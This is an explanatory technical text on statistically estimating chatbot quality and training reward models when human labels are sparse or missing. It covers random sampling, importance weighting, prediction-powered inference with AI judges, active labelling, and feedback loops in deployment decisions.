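Most of the methods so far need an assumption about why some cases lack a label. A company can avoid that assumption by choosing at random which cases people label. In the chatbot example, it could draw 200 of the 5,000 chat responses and 200 of the 5,000 factual answers, and pay someone to judge every one. On average, 120 of the chat responses and 160 of the factual answers would be good, which gives the correct figures of 60% and 80%, with margins of error of about 7 and 6 points. The 20-point difference has a margin of about 9, so the company would almost certainly rank the two types correctly. The 420 ratings that users volunteered gave the wrong order, even though there were slightly more of them.

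Random choice works because the company sets the propensity. Every response has a 4% chance of a label, regardless of its quality or what the user knew about it, so labels are missing completely at random. The margin of error depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the number of responses. Even if the chatbot gave five million factual answers, 200 labels would estimate the share of good ones to within 6 percentage points.

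### Problems that random choice leaves

Raters can still be wrong. Suppose 80% of factual answers are good. If raters reject 5% of the good answers and approve half of the bad ones because they lack time to check, they will approve 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of all factual answers. A larger sample will make the company more certain of this figure but won't correct it.

Even when answers are chosen at random, annotators can skip some of them, so the labelled answers may no longer be a random sample. Suppose annotators skip 40 of the 200 factual answers and approve 130 of the other 160, or 81%. If the company sends a random 20 of the skipped answers to a specialist, who approves 12, it can count each of the specialist's verdicts twice and estimate the approval rate for all 200 as (130 + 24)/200 = 77%. The problem is much worse when the company asks users instead of paid annotators, because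 most users may ignore the request.

A random sample also represents only the pool it came from. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes an audit of a program that classifies pictures of clothes. The auditors wanted its error rate on pictures rotated by 20 degrees, and they assumed a limit on how far these could differ from ordinary pictures. No number of labels on ordinary pictures alone gave the precision they wanted, but labelling some of both kinds did. A company that samples only English conversations has the same problem if it wants to know how its chatbot performs in Swahili.

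### Ruling out rare failures

When failures are rare, reviewers need a large random sample to estimate how often they occur. Suppose reviewers check n random responses and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no failures in 200 responses, a failure rate of up to 1.5% is still plausible.

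A chatbot that gives a million answers a day would fail 100 times a day if its failure rate were 1 in 10,000. To rule out a rate that high, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 responses without finding a failure, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Even if the model meets the standard, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, reviewers will find at least one failure 78% of the time, and the company will then need more labels.

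Companies can get more from their labels by checking suspicious responses more often, provided they record each response's chance of being checked. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million responses as possibly harmful. Reviewers label a random 2,000 of the flagged responses (a 1-in-5 chance for each) and a random 2,000 of the other 990,000 (a 1-in-495 chance). They find 60 harmful responses, all of them flagged. Each had a 1-in-5 chance of being labelled, so it counts five times, and the estimate is 300 harmful responses, or 0.03% of the total, with a margin of about 70. Dividing 60 by 4,000 without adjusting for these chances would give 1.5%, 50 times too high. An ordinary random sample of 4,000 would have contained only about one harmful response.

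The unflagged responses are now the main source of uncertainty. The reviewers found no harmful responses in a sample of 2,000, but that result is compatible with a rate of 0.15%, which would mean the classifier missed almost 1,500 harmful responses. If the reviewers had found one, it would have counted as 495 and more than doubled the estimate.

### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

Many developers now use an AI judge, a language model that grades responses. It can grade everything cheaply, but its mistakes may be systematic. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on all cases with human labels on a random sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a version for averages:

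$$\hat{E}[Y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}(Y_i - \hat Y_i)$$

Here Ŷ is the judge's verdict, n is the number of cases, and m is the number with a human label. The first term is the judge's average verdict, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge approves 97.5% of the good factual answers and 30% of the bad ones. A typical random sample of 200 would look like this:

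| | All 5,000 factual answers | Random sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Good according to the judge | 4,200 (84%) | 168 (84%) |
| Good according to people | Unknown | 160 (80%) |

The judge's score is four points too high on the sample, so the company subtracts four points from 84% and gets 80%. The company doesn't have to know why the judge makes mistakes.

The human sample alone would also give 80%, so the benefit of the judge is precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for yes-or-no labels, which simplifies to

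$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where p is the share the judge approves (84%), d is the share on which judge and people disagree (8%), and b is the judge's average error (4 points). The margin is 4 points instead of 6, about what 380 human labels would give without the judge.

A weaker judge helps less. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends estimating the equivalent number of human labels as

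$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/n)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 30 human labels, 300 judged cases and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 47, a gain of only 17 labels. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study, and discarding the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

Using the judge's scores without correction is risky. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. Arawjo gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. Six AI judges graded the essays, and their average grades agreed well with human grades on 30 random essays per topic. The judges' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters had also graded every essay, and their grades did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mostly overrated one topic.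 After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the human sample 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, as often as an analysis of the human grades alone.

### When reviewers pick the sample

The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample as in all the answers. Choosing the sample at random ensures this, apart from chance variation. Suppose reviewers instead pick 200 answers themselves. If they prefer short, easy questions and agree with the judge on all 200 answers, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 84%. The company would also think the estimate was extremely precise, because the sample contains no disagreements.

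If the reviewers instead pick answers that users complained about, the estimate is too low, because the judge makes most of its mistakes on bad answers and the sample contains too many of them. Suppose 80 of those 200 answers are good and the judge is as reliable as before. It approves 78 of the good answers and 36 of the bad ones, or 57% of the 200, while people approve 40%. The correction is now −17 points, which gives an estimate of 67%.

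In experiments with house prices, Song and colleagues found that when labels were missing not at random, every version of the method was biased, as was the plain average of the labelled cases. They also warn against using the same labels to train a model and to correct it, because the model will make fewer errors on those cases than on new ones. Arawjo counts even informal changes to an AI judge's instructions as this kind of reuse if they are made after looking at disagreements in the sample.

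### Sampling where the judge is unsure

Companies can also use a judge while making some cases more likely to be labelled than others. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) choose the probability π(X) that each case gets a label, then apply the doubly robust estimator with the judge's verdicts as its predictions. Because they know π exactly, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If π is the same for every case, the method becomes prediction-powered inference. They show that the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of case.

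The judge in the example is wrong about 400 of the 5,000 factual answers. Suppose it reports low confidence on 1,000 answers, which contain 300 of the errors, and high confidence on the other 4,000, which contain 100. If the company labels 100 answers from each group, the margin of error falls from 3.8 to 3.2 points (treating the 5,000 answers as the whole population). If every answer had the same chance of being labelled, the company would need about 286 labels for the same precision. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels in some experiments, but compared with a method that doesn't use predictions at all.

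If the judge's confidence is misleading, the same plan gives a wider margin than equal chances would. Suppose 300 of the errors are among the confident answers and 100 among the unsure ones. Each error that reviewers find among the confident answers counts 40 times, and the margin grows to 4.4 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports an experiment with survey data in which this happened. Zrnic and Candès reduce the risk by mixing their rule with equal chances. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn a labelling rule that minimizes the variance.

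### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers who want to train a reward model, not measure an average, usually look for the comparisons that will teach it the most. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, calculate this with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of features that the reward model computes for two responses, and p is the probability that people prefer the first, the comparison contributes

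$$p(1-p)\,(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)^{\top}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.05 when 95% prefer one response, so an evenly split pair is about five times as informative. The rest of the formula gives more weight to pairs whose features differ, because two nearly identical responses are evenly matched but labelling them adds little information. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets with three language models, and two rules based on Fisher information gave the best and most stable results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a guarantee on how many labels such a method needs, depending on how difficult the problem is.

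*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses people compare. Half the time, the method generates both responses with the current policy. Otherwise, it generates one with a version of the policy that slightly exaggerates what training has changed, and the other with a version that partly undoes the change. In one set-up, this method needed over 40% less labelling and computation to reach the same final reward, although generating each pair took 1.5 times as much computation. The experiments used a reward model instead of people, both to generate preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula and to score the final policies. The saving might be smaller with human preferences that don't fit the formula.

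The largest reported saving comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. Their method works as follows:

1. Have a language model label every comparison.
2. Train a reward model on those labels.
3. Rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given.
4. Reverse the labels with which it disagrees most strongly, and have people label some of the next ones.
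5. Retrain on the human labels and the AI labels with which the reward model agreed most, then repeat from step 3.

Human labels for 6% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF raised accuracy on test data from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. In a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the comparisons raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Language models trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than models trained only on human labels, as judged by another language model. Adding the same number of human labels to comparisons chosen at random improved accuracy far less.

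*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests feedback when the policy and the reward model disagree, for example when the reward model gives a high score to a response that the policy would rarely produce. On a test of helpfulness, policies trained with this feedback reached an average reward of up to 3.36, compared with 1.03 for the same number of randomly chosen examples and −2.32 for no extra feedback. The feedback came from other models, including GPT-4o, instead of human reviewers, and the paper does not report how many labels the method saved.

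### When choosing cases is harmless

All these methods choose comparisons using only the text and the models' scores. The labels are therefore missing at random, and a flexible reward model can learn the right preferences for any kind of comparison that gets enough labels.

The labelled comparisons are still a misleading test set. Suppose a reward model is right about 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, and 20% of all pairs are close. Its accuracy on all pairs is 87%, but if 90% of the labelled pairs are close, its accuracy on those is only 59%. To correct for this, a developer can weight each labelled pair by the inverse of its recorded chance of selection, or keep a separate random sample for testing.

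A rule for choosing which cases to label is dangerous when it gives some cases no chance of a label. Rules that select only cases where models disagree miss the mistakes that the models share. Suppose two models grade 10,000 answers and disagree on 1,000. They both approve 8,500 of the others, but 400 of those recommend an outdated drug dose. Reviewers who label only the 1,000 disagreements will see none of these 400. If they also checked a random 200 of the 8,500, they would find about nine outdated doses on average and would almost certainly find at least one.

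Shared mistakes seem to be common. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) compared several AI readers of administrative documents with human labels and found that the AI readers were wrong on the same documents far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Two independent readers who are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of documents. Some documents may be harder for everyone, but reviewers who look only at disagreements would miss these shared errors whatever their cause.

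Liu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that agreement is usually trustworthy when the policy is already strong. Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, drawn from those where the reward model agrees most strongly with the AI labels. These checks could reveal a general misunderstanding of the task, but probably not an error in labelling one kind of response. If GPT-4o consistently mislabelled that kind, the reward model could learn the mistake and then agree with the labels. The high accuracy on test data shows that such errors weren't widespread in the two datasets, but a rare but serious error would hardly affect the average.

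### Decisions that determine the next labels

After release, a model's decisions can determine which labels it gets next. Suppose AI agents write changes to a company's databases, and a model decides which to deploy. A change that works saves two hours of staff time and one that fails wastes eight, so a kind of change is worth deploying if more than 80% work. For one kind, 90% would work, but by bad luck only seven of the first ten do. The chance of seven or fewer is 7%. If the model stops deploying a kind of change when its observed success rate falls below 80%, it will reject all later changes of this kind and get no new results that could correct the mistake.

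If the model wrongly classifies a kind of change as safe, it keeps deploying changes of that kind, and the accumulating failures correct the mistake. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be safe changes that the model rejects.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a simplified case in which all candidates look alike. If later gains count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept candidates until the results are bad enough, then stop for good. This policy is more lenient at the start, when each result is more informative. It can still end up rejecting good candidates forever, because past some point the expected loss from accepting more outweighs the value of what their results would reveal. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting, since a limited number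 of bad decisions has no effect on an average over endless decisions.

Wei cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues for candidates who differ. Policies trained on an existing policy's data may never become optimal if that policy accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off, but they can if it gives every kind of candidate some chance of acceptance. Wei also mentions predictive policing. Police find crimes only where they patrol, so a model trained on records of those crimes can keep sending them back to the same places.

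RLHF can create a similar loop. If the reward model scores a kind of response too low, training makes the policy produce it less often. Later comparisons then rarely include that kind of response, so they provide little evidence of the reward model's error.

### What exploration costs

The usual remedy, called exploration, is to accept a small random sample of the cases that the model would reject. Suppose the agents write 10,000 changes a year that the model would reject, and the company deploys a random 200 of them. If 90% work, the trial saves 180 × 2 − 20 × 8 = 200 hours, and the company learns the success rate to within about four percentage points. Deploying the other 9,800 would then save about 9,800 hours a year. If only half work, the company loses 600 hours on the trial and learns that the model was right to reject these changes.

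This calculation is less attractive when failures are severe or fall on other people. A court that released high-risk defendants at random would endanger the public to collect data. A company can limit the danger by exploring less often where a failure would do more harm, as long as every case has some chance of being chosen and the company records that chance.

For many AI responses, exploration doesn't have to put anyone at risk, because an expert can still read a blocked answer and engineers can often run a rejected program on a test system. The company has to accept risk only when the label depends on what happens in real use, such as whether a change causes an outage under normal traffic.

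### What an A/B test randomises

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so if every answer had a label, the difference between the groups' labels would be the effect of the new version. But users still decide whether to rate an answer, and the version may affect that decision.

With Y(a) for the quality of the answer that version a would give, and S(a) = 1 if the user would rate it, random assignment allows the company to estimate E[Y(a) | S(a) = 1]. It wants E[Y(a)]. Suppose a new version gives more good answers, but it solves problems so quickly that satisfied users leave without rating:

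| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good answers | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 14,000 (2% of good answers) | 8,000 (1% of good answers) |
| Thumbs-down | 12,000 (4% of bad answers) | 8,000 (4% of bad answers) |
| Share positive | 54% | 50% |

The new version is ten points better but looks four points worse, and with this many ratings the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

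The test correctly measures anything that the company records for everyone. The new version does cause fewer thumbs-up, just as training on hearts caused more hearts in Meta's trial. But it is a mistake to treat such a change as a change in quality, and OpenAI risked the same mistake if it relied on thumbs ratings in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

A company can fix this by drawing 400 random answers from each version and having people judge them without knowing which version produced them. On average, they would rate 70% of one version's answers and 80% of the other's as good, a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about 6 points.

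If people who dislike the new version stop using it, its later conversations come mostly from people who like it, and even a random sample of those conversations will make it look better than it is. The company can avoid this problem by sampling only the first answer each user receives after assignment, but those answers can't show how well the versions handle longer conversations.
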